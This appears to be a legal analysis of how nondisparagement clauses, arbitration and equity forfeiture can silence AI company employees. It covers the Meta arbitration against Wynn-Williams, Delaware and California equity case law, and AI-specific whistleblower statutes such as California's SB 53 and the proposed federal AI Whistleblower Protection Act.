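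The Speak Out Act of December 2022 bars courts from enforcing a nondisclosure or nondisparagement clause in a dispute over sexual harassment or sexual assault, if the person agreed to the clause before the dispute arose. It does not cover warnings about AI models, fraud or any other danger. It also does not cover clauses that people sign after a dispute has begun, which include the clauses in most settlements and many exit agreements. Employers may still offer clauses that the Act makes unenforceable, because it sets no penalty for doing so. Because the Act provides only that these clauses are not "judicially enforceable", a company could argue that it does not bind an arbitrator until someone asks a court to enforce the arbitrator's award.

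The Defend Trade Secrets Act, in Section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code, grants immunity for confidential reports to officials and lawyers about suspected violations of any law. The immunity also covers trade secrets in court papers filed under seal. Contracts that restrict the use of confidential information must mention the immunity. A company that omits the notice can still sue, but it cannot collect extra damages or legal fees under the Act from the employee it failed to tell.

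The immunity has several gaps. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, or warnings about legal conduct that the speaker thinks is dangerous. It does not excuse breaking into files. It protects only against liability under trade secret law, so a company might try suing for breach of contract over information that is confidential but not valuable enough to be a trade secret.

A person who qualifies for whistleblower immunity may still have to go through part of a lawsuit before a court applies it. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company employee gave his lawyer documents he had taken from work. The federal judge refused to dismiss the company's claim because it was too early to tell what the employee had taken and whether he meant to use it only to report a violation.

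### Meta and Wynn-Williams

Wynn-Williams signed her severance agreement on 7 September 2017, two weeks after the company fired her. According to the text quoted in her complaint, the ban on critical comments also covered Meta's products, its finances and how she came to leave. She could still give good-faith opinions in later jobs, but only if they were not disparaging and did not use confidential information. Meta promised in return not to disparage her publicly. She also gave up any money from a claim that a government agency might bring on her behalf, a term much like those the SEC has penalised at other companies. All disputes were to go to the American Arbitration Association, a private body that supplies arbitrators.

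Meta told a judge that the whistleblower had accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. If so, Meta gave her something new in exchange for her silence, regardless of what else it required her to do to recover her expenses.

Wynn-Williams first went to the government, giving the SEC a 78-page report in April 2024 on Facebook's dealings with China and sexual harassment at the company, and filing a complaint with the Justice Department in March 2025. Meta began its arbitration on 7 March 2025, days before her memoir *Careless People* came out. At the hearing on 11 March, her publisher, Macmillan, argued that the agreement did not bind it, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Wynn-Williams did not attend. She alleges that Meta sent notice only to a defunct email address from its old records, then emailed the result to her working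 address the next day.

The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ruled on 12 March that Meta was likely to show that she had broken the clause, and that it would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without emergency relief, according to The Washington Times (2025). He ordered her to stop making disparaging or critical comments about Meta, whether or not she believed them to be true. She also had to stop promoting the book and, as far as she could, stop distributing it and retract her earlier criticisms. The order quotes the old clause but goes beyond its terms, which did not mention promoting a book. It contains no finding that any passage in the book was false, or that any particular passage was disparaging.

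She asked Gowen to withdraw the order, and he refused on 31 March. According to her complaint, his reasons suggested that she "is not permitted to engage in informal discussions with legislators" in the United States or Europe, because the legislators might repeat her claims in public. For outside oversight, this is the most worrying part of the case. She testified to a Senate subcommittee anyway on 9 April, and Meta would not tell a reporter whether it planned to seek sanctions over the testimony.

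The threatened damages of $50,000 for each breach have so far been larger than any known payment. In September 2025 the British member of Parliament Louise Haigh said that Wynn-Williams was "on the verge of bankruptcy". Meta replied that she had not had to make any payments, RNZ (2025) reported. Both statements could be true, since legal bills and lost speaking fees can bankrupt someone who has not yet paid any damages. She says she has turned down hundreds of invitations to discuss the book, including from CNN, *The New York Times* and the British and European parliaments.

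A second arbitrator took over to decide the case itself. In March 2026 he confirmed that she could speak about artificial intelligence and other subjects in her field. Six weeks later he said she had probably violated the order if she appeared at an event where she should have known her book would be on sale, or that her presence would encourage sales. Her lawyers asked him to be more precise, and by her account he declined. On 31 May she sat silently through a panel discussion at the Hay Festival in Wales. Meta asked for sanctions over that too, arguing that the other panelists had criticised the company and that the controversy had sold books.

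On 25 June 2026 she sued Meta in federal court in San Francisco. *Plaintiff's Mot. to Vacate Award & Mot. for Prelim. Injunction* (2026), filed with the complaint, argues that the order exceeds the arbitrator's authority and violates the First Amendment. In the complaint, she also challenges the severance agreement on several grounds, which vary in strength.

One argument is duress, which is difficult for someone who kept the agreement for years before challenging it. Her strongest point concerns her expenses. California requires employers to reimburse necessary work costs, and *Edwards* confirmed that employees cannot waive that right, so Meta had no right to make her sign anything to get the money. She also says Meta never paid about $311,000 of it. If she can prove that this was a serious breach of the severance agreement, she may be released from her own promises under it, including the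 one to keep quiet.

Another argument relies on Meta's public statements. In 2022 she helped campaign for a shareholder resolution asking Meta to follow the Silenced No More Act. Meta's board told shareholders that the company did not require staff to sign nondisparagement clauses "that would prevent them from discussing workplace conduct". She says she wrote the book relying on that statement and on Meta's earlier promise about arbitrating harassment claims. But the board was describing Meta's practice at the time, and a court may not read that as a promise to give up old contracts.

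The date of her agreement and her seniority both weaken her statutory arguments. The Silenced No More Act took effect more than four years after she signed, and courts usually apply new statutes only to later contracts. She also relies on the federal labor law that the NLRB applied to Meta's layoff agreements, but that law excludes supervisors and managers. Her complaint therefore stresses that, despite her title, she could not hire or discipline anyone on her own judgment. That might keep her from counting as a supervisor, but not from counting as a manager.

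A federal judge heard arguments on the emergency order in August 2026, and the arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. By early December there were no reports of a decision from either. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*, published on 2 December, described the order as still in force, almost 21 months after Gowen issued it. Wynn-Williams gave a public lecture in London in late November without directly addressing the subject of her book. In an essay quoted in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026), she wrote, "You start to rehearse sentences before you say them."

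Her account still reached the public despite the order. The book became a bestseller, and the broadcaster Emily Maitlis had interviewed her before the order took effect. *Emily Maitlis's diary* (2026) describes this as the author's first and last interview about the book. But the order stopped her from publicly answering questions, responding to Meta's denials and adding to what she had written.

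### Why an arbitrator can act before a court

A judge would have been much more reluctant to give Meta such an order. American courts are very wary of "prior restraints", orders that ban speech before anyone has proved it unlawful. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the California Supreme Court allowed an order against repeating certain statements only because a trial court had already found them defamatory. The judge in *Perricone* did enforce a promise of silence with such an order, so Wynn-Williams's lawyers go too far in claiming that Meta could never have obtained its order in court. But Meta would have had to persuade a judge that the promise was valid and the restraint constitutional.

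The dispute over Mary Trump's family memoir suggests how that might have gone. In June 2020 Donald Trump's brother asked a New York court to stop the book, citing a confidentiality clause Mary Trump had signed in 2001. A judge temporarily barred her and her publisher from releasing it. An appeals judge lifted the order for the publisher the next day, and the first judge lifted it for Mary Trump two weeks after issuing it.

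Arbitration changes who decides whether a contract is legal. Under *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006), a person who claims that her whole contract is illegal must normally make that argument to the arbitrator. A court will hear her first only if she challenges the arbitration clause itself, which the Supreme Court treats as a separate agreement that can survive even if the rest of the contract fails. So if a former employee argues that her nondisparagement clause violates California public policy, an arbitrator empowered by the same contract decides.

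Gowen, the arbitrator, could act without finally deciding the dispute, because emergency relief is meant to keep things as they are until a full hearing. He needed to find only that Meta would probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair, and he did so within five days of Meta's filing. Because an arbitrator is a private person working under a contract, Meta can argue that the constitutional limits on judges do not apply to him.

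An arbitrator cannot jail or fine anyone as a judge can. To make a person obey, the company has to ask a court to confirm the award, and since Wynn-Williams lives in London, Meta would have to enforce it abroad. If she had ignored the order, each appearance would have given Meta another claim for money before the same arbitrator, so a cautious person would obey before a court became involved.

A court can review the order, but only on narrow grounds. Under *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), federal judges can overturn an award for corruption, serious procedural unfairness, or an arbitrator exceeding his powers, but not merely because he got the law wrong. Wynn-Williams argues that the arbitrator exceeded his powers. The court in *Brown* did set aside an award that enforced an illegal clause, but it was applying California's own arbitration law, and a federal judge might not do the same. The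 state's anti-SLAPP statute does not help either, because a California appeals court held in *Sheppard v. Lightpost Museum Fund* (2006) that it does not apply to claims in arbitration.

A federal law, the Ending Forced Arbitration Act of 2022, lets people who allege sexual harassment take related cases to court despite an earlier agreement to arbitrate. A judge, not the arbitrator, decides whether the Act applies. Wynn-Williams invokes it. The Act covers only agreements made before the dispute, however, and Meta can answer that her dispute over harassment had already begun when she signed in 2017. An AI researcher whose complaint is about a model would have no similar exception to invoke.

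### One statement to a regulator and to a newspaper

Suppose Ines, the research engineer, worked in San Francisco and left the company in 2025. Her exit agreement bars any statement, "true or false", that could harm the company's reputation. It also has an arbitration clause and a standard confidentiality clause, with no carve-outs. She wants to say, "The company released its new model after it failed our test for helping people make biological weapons." She knows from internal results that this is true.

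She takes it first to the California attorney general. If the company had advertised that it releases only models that pass this test, she would have reasonable cause to suspect false advertising, which is illegal in California. Section 1102.5 would then protect her, although the company might argue that the section no longer covers her because she has left. The federal immunity would cover any trade secrets in the test results, as long as she disclosed them in confidence and only to report the suspected violation. A court would also have good grounds under *Astra* to refuse to enforce either clause. She would be reasonably safe, especially if she described the results without copying large numbers of files.

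The same statement to the same official would be riskier for Ines if the company had never advertised anything about its tests. Unless the release broke some other law, such as SB 53 (California's frontier AI safety statute), neither Section 1102.5 nor the trade-secret immunity would apply, and she would have to rely on the public-policy test alone. She could argue that officials need to know about a serious danger even when no law yet forbids it. A judge might well agree, but *Astra* concerned an agency investigating violations of a statute, so she would be asking the court to go further than that ruling.

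Ines then repeats her sentence to a newspaper. Section 1102.5 and the trade-secret immunity do not cover disclosures to journalists, and her earlier report to the attorney general does not protect her when she tells anyone else. The publicity might also make that first disclosure look worse, because the company could argue that she had not gone to the attorney general *solely* to report a violation.

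The nondisparagement clause would be the easier of the two to defeat. It has no end date, covers true statements and lacks the carve-out that the Silenced No More Act requires, so she could cite both *Denson* and the Act. If the company had advertised falsely, she could also argue that she was disclosing conduct she believed to be unlawful. The company would reply that misleading customers is not an unlawful act "in the workplace". It might also ask the arbitrator to narrow the clause to make it lawful instead of striking it out.

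Even if she won on that, she would still have revealed a nonpublic test result. A confidentiality clause limited to such results is reasonable on its face, and neither *Denson* nor *Brown* would clearly defeat it. She would have to persuade an arbitrator that the public's interest in knowing about the test outweighed the company's interest in keeping it private. She would be safer writing an essay that called the release reckless but relied only on the company's published safety reports, because that could breach only the nondisparagement clause.

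The newspaper never signed anything, so, like Macmillan, it could probably publish what it already had. The company's quickest option would be to seek an emergency order against Ines. If the court granted it, the story might still appear, but Ines could not explain the test to other reporters or reply when the company called her account misleading.

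## Whether a company can take back equity from those who speak

The company needs an arbitrator's order to make Ines stay silent, but it may be able to cancel her vested units without one. If she sued to get them back, her case would depend on the equity plan as much as on her promise of silence. California protects earned wages from almost any private agreement, so the main question in that state is whether equity counts as wages. Delaware judges, whose state's law governs many equity plans, tend to treat forfeiture as a consequence the employee agreed to.

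### Equity as wages in California

California's Labor Code requires employers to pay earned wages immediately to people they dismiss, and within 72 hours to people who quit without notice (Sections 201 and 202). Section 206.5 forbids an employer to require "a release of a claim or right on account of wages due" before paying those wages. Such a release is void, and demanding one is a misdemeanor. Under Section 219, employers and employees cannot agree otherwise.

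If vested units are wages, a company cannot hold them back until a departing employee signs. Section 206.5 covers releases, not promises of silence, but under the payment deadlines the company cannot wait for either. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide for employers, warns that making deferred pay part of a departing employee's settlement "can backfire in California" for this reason.

The leading case on forfeited stock is the California Supreme Court's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5 percent of his pay as discounted company shares. If he resigned within two years of receiving them, he would lose both the shares and the pay he had used to buy them. He resigned early and sued for the money. The court agreed that the shares were wages, but it held that an employee earns incentive pay only by meeting its conditions. Schachter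 had not stayed long enough, so the company owed him nothing.

An AI researcher whose units have vested has already met the service requirement. The company could argue that signing the exit agreement is a further condition, so even vested units are not earned until the researcher signs. That is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of "vested", and it fits poorly with *Schachter*, which treats incentive pay as a way to encourage good service. A promise made on the last day brings the company no more service.

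A later decision makes the wage argument harder for some kinds of equity. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* (2024), the California Court of Appeal held that stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, are not wages. Skillz, a mobile gaming company, had dismissed Gautam Shah two days after he forwarded a confidential report to his personal email, and had canceled about 60,000 of his vested options. Fox Rothschild's *Stock Options Are Not Wages Under the California Labor Code* (2024) explains that the code defines wages as amounts that are "fixed or ascertained", and the value of an option depends on the share price.

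OpenAI's profit participation units fall between Schachter's shares and Shah's options. Employees did not have to buy them at a set price, but their value depended on the company's future. No published decision appears to have settled whether such units are wages.

Shah won his claim for breach of contract, which did not depend on wage law. The appeals court set his damages at $6.7 million, which Proskauer (2024) notes was based on the average share price after Skillz had gone public and its staff could sell. That was more than three years after his dismissal. An AI company that wrongly cancels someone's units shortly before listing its shares could owe far more than the units were worth when it cancelled them. But Shah could not recover punitive damages, because his options were not wages.

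A company can also threaten critics' equity through terms that don't mention criticism. The Skillz plan let the company cancel vested options when it dismissed someone for cause, which included "any act which is injurious" to Skillz. A company with a similar plan could try to treat a current employee's public warning as such an act.

Section 206.5 has an exception for genuine disputes. In *Chindarah v. Pick Up Stix, Inc.* (2009), a California appeals court upheld releases signed by restaurant workers because the company disputed in good faith that it owed them any more wages. An AI company could claim a similar dispute over whether its units are wages. Its case would be weaker if it had acknowledged that the units were vested and held them back only to get a signature.

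### Forfeiture as a condition in Delaware

The Delaware approach comes from *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie*, a 2024 Delaware Supreme Court decision. Brad Ainslie and five other partners left the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald in 2010 and 2011 and joined competitors within a year. The partnership agreement spread some of the money due to departing partners over four years and let the firm stop paying anyone who competed with it. Cantor withheld between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million from each of the six.

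In *Ainslie v. Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P.* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the partners, finding the terms an unreasonable restraint on competition. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that not competing was a "condition precedent", something that had to be true before Cantor owed the partners the money. The partners were still free to compete, and losing the money if they did was not a penalty for breaking a promise.

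This is called the employee choice doctrine because it assumes that a person who leaves voluntarily has weighed the money against the new job. The court also relied on Delaware's limited partnership statute, which allows penalties and forfeitures that ordinary contract law would not, so the decision seemed to apply only to partners in firms like Cantor.

Eleven months later, *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (2024) removed that limit. Rutledge managed a plant for a car-parts company on a salary of $109,000. LKQ had given him stock units on condition that he not join a competitor within nine months of leaving. He joined one sooner, and LKQ demanded the proceeds of eight years of stock, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, though the shares had vested and he had sold them. The Delaware Supreme Court advised the federal court hearing the case that the Cantor ruling also applied to ordinary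 employees' stock agreements, including terms requiring repayment.

The court did not decide whether judges should review a repayment term for reasonableness if it is "so extreme in duration and financial hardship" that an unsophisticated person had no real choice. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the federal appeals court then sent the case back to determine only whether Rutledge had broken the agreements, not whether they were reasonable.

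A company may even be able to take back an employee's equity and still enforce the promise the employee made in exchange for it. McDonald and Bookout's *Delaware Affirms Adequacy of Equity Awards as Non-Compete Contract Consideration Despite Forfeiture* describes a February 2026 case about Doorly, who received units under an agreement in which he promised not to compete. His employer dismissed him for starting a rival business, canceled the units and sued to enforce the promise. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the promise did not fail for lack of consideration, because the units had value when he made it. By that reasoning, an AI company could cancel Ines's units and still try to enforce her promise to stay silent.

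### From competing to speaking

No published ruling appears to decide whether a company may take vested equity because the holder criticized it. The Delaware cases concern people who competed. Cantor's agreement also barred departing partners from making disparaging comments to the media, and those who did could lose some of the same payments. The firm's managing partner could decide "in its sole and absolute discretion" whether anyone had broken this rule. But Cantor had not accused the six partners of disparaging it, and the Supreme Court did not rule on the disparagement term.

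A company would argue that penalties for speech are easier to defend than penalties for competition. A ban on competing can stop people from earning a living, and the court still allowed Cantor to withhold millions. Someone who loses units for criticizing the company can still work anywhere. If Delaware courts enforce harsh terms that well-advised people accepted about their careers, they might also enforce terms about what those people say.

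However, the idea of employee choice suits competition better than it suits a safety warning. Rutledge could compare his new salary with the stock he stood to lose. A researcher who warns the public about a model usually earns nothing by doing so, so she may keep quiet even when the warning is worth far more to the public than her units are to her. The Delaware court also said that freedom of contract can yield to a stronger public policy, and a judge could find such a policy in the statutes that protect reports to regulators.

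Rutledge's restriction ended after nine months and Cantor's after four years, while the promise of silence to OpenAI was for life. OpenAI's units also made up most of many employees' pay. Both facts bring the case closer to the extreme one that the court left open, although a well-paid AI researcher may struggle to convince a judge that she was unsophisticated.

Whether a company can take back equity may depend on how it worded the threat. Under Ines's agreement, she loses her units "on any breach" of her promise not to criticize the company. The Chancery judge in Ainslie's case held that nobody can breach a void promise, so breaking one cannot trigger a forfeiture. The Supreme Court reversed the judge's decision on other grounds and left that reasoning alone. If Ines's promise is void under California law or federal labor law, she can argue that she never breached it and keeps her units.

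If the plan instead made units payable only to people who had made no critical statement, Ines would have broken no promise, and the company could call her silence a condition, as Cantor did with not competing. This difference in wording matters more since another ruling of February 2026. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms That Unreasonable Restrictive Covenants Are Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that Delaware judges must still test employees' promises not to compete for reasonableness, even if the employer asks only for money. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to draft silence as a condition rather than a promise.

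Ainslie's case also included a dispute more like OpenAI's threat. Cantor withheld his first payment because he would not sign a release of claims. The Chancery judge upheld Cantor's decision, and Ainslie did not appeal. But the partnership agreement had expressly allowed Cantor to demand a release, and Ainslie was refusing to give up legal claims rather than refusing to keep quiet. OpenAI's onboarding papers mentioned only a "general release". An employee could accept that she had to sign one under Ainslie's case and still argue that OpenAI had no right to add a lifelong nondisparagement clause.

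### Taking the value without canceling the units

A company can take most of the value of someone's equity without canceling any of it. Many plans give the company a right to repurchase a former employee's units whether or not she wants to sell. If she holds 20,000 units that investors would buy for $100 each, her stake is worth $2 million. If the plan lets the company buy them for $5 each after a breach, she receives $100,000.

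Cantor's agreement worked similarly. When partners broke their obligations, the firm redeemed their units for a base amount and owed them nothing further. Former holders may also find it hard to check whether a price is fair. National Law Review's *Chancery Bars Claim Based on Latches Regarding Price for Redemption of Units* (2026) describes a case in which a company allegedly hid newer valuation data to lower the price it paid for someone's units. The judge rejected the claim because it came too late.

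The legal form of the equity affects a company's power to take it back. Delaware lets partnerships, and the limited liability companies that many firms use to hold staff equity, write forfeitures into their founding agreements. A corporation has less freedom to impose conditions if its charter promises shareholders payment without them. Chancery Pulse (2026), a digest of Delaware rulings, reports that in April 2026 a judge found that a corporation broke its charter by withholding shareholders' merger proceeds until they signed a release.

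A company's safest method may be to leave critics out of share sales, since it often has no duty to let anyone sell. The best-documented dispute of this kind involves TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance. Sternlicht (2024), in *TikTok shareholders who make any 'disparaging statement' about the company…*, reported that the shareholder terms banned "any critical, adverse or disparaging statement" about the company, and that shareholders who broke the ban risked losing all their restricted share units. Five lawyers told Sternlicht that the term was unusual but legal as long as it did not stop or punish complaints to government agencies.

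Patrick Ryan, a former TikTok manager with tens of thousands of shares, called the clause illegal in a LinkedIn post on 21 February 2024. On 4 March the company offered to buy back shares from current and former staff, but Ryan received no offer. He complained to California's labor regulator that the company was retaliating against him and had cost him millions of dollars. Several other former employees also received no offer and believed the company was leaving out people who had complained.

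None of this proves retaliation. Sternlicht noted that the missing offer could be explained by an administrative error or another reason Ryan was ineligible, and Ryan knew of nobody whose shares TikTok had seized. The NLRB also has a record of a charge alleging coercive rules at ByteDance, and Ryan was the lawyer for the person who filed it. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published ruling on the clause. Ryan's position shows why exclusion is difficult to challenge. He still owned his shares, and he had to prove why an email had not arrived.

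### Which state's law applies

Rutledge's dispute shows how much can depend on a choice-of-law clause, which names the state whose law governs a contract. Illinois law governed his separate promise not to compete, which the federal courts found unreasonable and refused to enforce. But Delaware law governed his stock agreements, so LKQ could still seek the money from his stock because he had taken the same new job. An AI company could likewise put its silence clause in a California employment contract and its forfeiture clause in a Delaware equity plan.

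California would probably resist that for staff who live and work there. The Delaware Supreme Court itself listed California among the states that treat forfeiture for competing much like a ban on competing. Section 925 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to require such staff, as a condition of employment, to litigate or arbitrate California disputes in another state or give up the protection of California law. It applies to contracts made or changed since the start of 2017. An employee can have the offending clause voided and ask the court to make the company pay her legal fees.

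Section 925 has gaps that matter to AI staff. It does not apply to an employee whose own lawyer helped negotiate the clause, so a senior researcher who had a lawyer may have less protection than a junior one who signed the standard form. A company could also argue that accepting equity was never a condition of the job. That argument is weak if the offer letter promised units as a large part of the pay, but stronger for an exit agreement, which the company offers when the job is already ending. Even if a court applies California law, Ines still has to show that it protects her units.

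Some Delaware judges have become less willing to apply Delaware law to workers in other states. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Refuses to Enforce Secret Forum Selection Clause* describes a June 2026 ruling about a mid-level telecoms employee in Oklahoma. His employer's parent company wanted a Delaware court to enforce promises in his equity award, but he had never received or seen the key documents. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster refused to order him to comply. TikTok's shareholders might have a similar argument, since Ryan and another former employee said the disparagement clause was not in the agreements they signed.

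A month earlier, Laster had ruled for William Blodgett, a co-founder of the housing firm Fairstead, who had sent confidential information to outside investors from a personal email account. Fairstead fired him and canceled all his equity. According to HRD's *Court limits employer's right to cancel fired exec's equity for cause*, an arbitrator found that his employment agreement allowed the firm to cancel only the part tied to pending deals. Laster held that the separate agreements governing his equity did not let Fairstead cancel the rest, because Blodgett had misbehaved as an employee, not as an owner. Laster also warned against using such agreements to police employees' conduct.

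OpenAI had based its power to cancel units on the documents of a separate holding company, so its former staff could have made a similar argument. That argument would be less useful against a plan like ByteDance's, which explicitly restricts what shareholders may say.

### The cost of a small risk

Suppose that Ines's units have doubled in value since she left and are now worth $2 million, roughly what Kokotajlo stood to lose by Sayidali and colleagues' account. Her lawyer thinks that if she speaks and the company cancels them, she has a 95 percent chance of getting them back. The case would cost her $150,000 in legal fees even if she won, because each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers. If the company is certain to act, her expected loss, meaning her average loss over many such cases, is:

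(5% × $2,000,000) + $150,000 = $250,000

If there is only a one-in-five chance that the company will act, her expected loss falls to $50,000, which is still a lot to lose for publishing an essay.

Even if her chance of losing the case fell from 5 percent to 1 percent, her expected loss would still be $170,000, mostly in legal fees. Defeating even an unenforceable forfeiture clause would cost her $150,000. The company pays almost nothing to keep the clause in its contracts, and it never has to defend the clause in court if everyone stays quiet.

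The average also understates the threat to someone with most of her wealth in one company. Suppose the units make up 85 percent of what Ines's family owns, the share Kokotajlo estimated for his own. The family would then have about $2.35 million, and about $200,000 left if she lost the case and paid her lawyers. Economists often assume that people care about proportional changes in their wealth, so that losing half of it hurts a rich person as much as a poor one. On that assumption, the 5 percent risk and the legal fees together are as bad for her as a certain loss of about $400,000.

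Ines might also have to wait years for the money. Shah lost his options in January 2018 and won his appeal in April 2024. Ainslie left Cantor in 2011, and in 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court sent his case back for further proceedings. During such a dispute, Ines could not use the units to buy a house or support herself while she looked for work outside the industry.

Rules about legal fees can change the calculation. Cantor's agreement required a partner who broke it to pay the firm's lawyers, and a term like that would add to Ines's loss if a court ruled against her. Under California wage law, by contrast, an employee who wins a claim for unpaid wages can usually recover reasonable legal fees from the employer. If a court treated Ines's units as wages and awarded her fees in full, she would pay her lawyers only if she lost, and her expected loss would fall from $250,000 to $107,500.

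## Whistleblower statutes written for AI staff

Much of Ines's expected loss comes from legal uncertainty. Most of the laws that might protect her were written for fraud, discrimination or labor disputes, so she would have to argue that they also cover a warning about an AI model. Lawmakers have begun to write rules specifically for AI staff. California's frontier AI safety statute, *SB 53*, has been in force since January 2026. The main proposal in Congress is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Section 113 of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 House draft, copies many of that bill's terms.

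| | SB 53 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Section 113 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of frontier developers who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Same as the bill |
| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's AI safety rules | Violations of federal law; a poor response to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Violations of federal law; disclosures of the kinds federal employees may make |
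| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, some people in the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, some people in the company | Same as the bill |
| Contrary contracts | Unlawful to make or enforce | Unenforceable | Unenforceable |
| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees; compensation not mentioned | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Same as the bill |

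### Who can use SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects only their "covered employees", meaning those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model causing injury after its developer loses control of it.

Ines tested whether a model could help people make biological weapons, so she would have fit this definition while she worked at the company. The colleague who helped decide which test results should stop a release would also have fit it, though federal labor law may exclude that colleague as a manager. An engineer who made the model run faster probably would not have fit it, even if he saw the failed test. Devin Kim, the engineer suing xAI, would have to show that handling such risks was part of his job.

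SB 53 does not protect Lena, who tested models on a six-month contract, if she was an independent contractor. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes that narrowed the bill.

The statute does not mention former employees. It should still apply to an exit agreement that someone signs before her last day ends, because she is an employee when she signs. It is less clear whether she still counts as a covered employee if she reports six months later. The company could point out that she is no longer responsible for assessing anything.

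She could answer with *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), in which the US Supreme Court held that federal discrimination law's ban on retaliation also protects former employees, even though that law, like SB 53, says only "employees". California courts don't have to read SB 53 the same way, so until one does, an employee is safer reporting before she leaves. Ines left in 2025, before the statute took effect, so her claim to its protection would be weak.

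### What SB 53 lets them report

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

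Biological weapons, Ines's concern, are on that list, but conventional explosives are not. A model that is extremely good at helping terrorists build and use conventional explosives would therefore probably not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI gave this example when discussing an earlier draft, which set the threshold at 100 people instead of 50. Harms that build up over many incidents, such as damage to children's mental health, do not qualify either.

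SB 53 lets staff report catastrophic risks, and also violations of the statute's own safety rules, however few people are in danger. Those rules include a duty to follow published safety frameworks and a ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by two whistleblower lawyers, wrongly describes catastrophic risk as the only thing staff can report under the statute.

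This second ground may be more useful. If the company's framework promised not to release a model that failed the biological weapons test, an employee could report the release without estimating how many people might die. A company can limit its exposure by making fewer promises in its framework, or vaguer ones that are hard to break.

### Recipients, contracts and internal channels

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits state legislators and the California Office of Emergency Services, although the same law requires that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. An employee who reported a violation of law to that office could rely on Section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute,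 but that section doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law.

The company may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The Institute for Law & AI examined a draft that mentioned rules, regulations and policies but not contracts, and thought individual nondisclosure agreements would not be covered. The final text includes contracts. Because it also bans enforcement, it should apply to contracts from before 2026.

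SB 53 is weaker than the labor board's *McLaren Macomb* rule in one respect. An employee who refuses to sign has not entered into a contract, so it's unclear whether the company breaks SB 53 merely by offering the contract. A company could also comply with SB 53, as with the SEC's rule, by adding a carve-out and keeping the rest of the clause.

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says the company must send the whistleblower a monthly update on its investigation and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that an officer or director accused in the report does not receive that summary.

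Staff could use the channel to get a warning past a manager who wanted to suppress it. The sender may not stay anonymous, though, if only four people have seen the test results. Outsiders also learn nothing through the channel, because the company does not have to pass the reports on to the attorney general.

### What an employee can win under SB 53, and whether anyone has

An employee who sues has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without her report. She can ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees, which matters to someone like Ines because legal fees made up most of her expected loss.

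The two lawyers in Bloomberg Government's article object that SB 53, unlike other California whistleblower laws, does not expressly let an employee recover lost income or compensation for distress. A judge might allow it anyway, but few people would want to depend on that with their equity at stake. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million apply to violations of its transparency rules, not to silencing staff.

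No court appears to have published a ruling on these protections by early December 2026. The lack of rulings is a poor measure of how many people have used them, because anonymous internal reports leave no public trace and the attorney general does not announce each tip. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymous totals each year, which should provide the first official count of reports to that office.

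### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to SB 53, appears to contain no whistleblower terms. This omission matters less because Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects current and former employees of private companies who tell a supervisor or a public body, such as a legislature, about something they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if it is legal. The employee usually has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body.

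Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. Illinois is another, since its whistleblower law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger in good faith, according to the Institute for Law & AI. These two general statutes therefore cover more people at an AI company, and more kinds of danger, than the California law written for AI staff, but most staff at the leading companies work in California.

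### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The federal bill, S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House, would protect staff throughout the United States. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, whether or not their employer is a frontier developer. Lena, Tomas, Ines and the engineer who made the model run faster would all qualify.

They could report any violation of federal law connected with AI. They could also report a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, and the danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Finally, they could report security lapses that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. They would only need to reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these descriptions.

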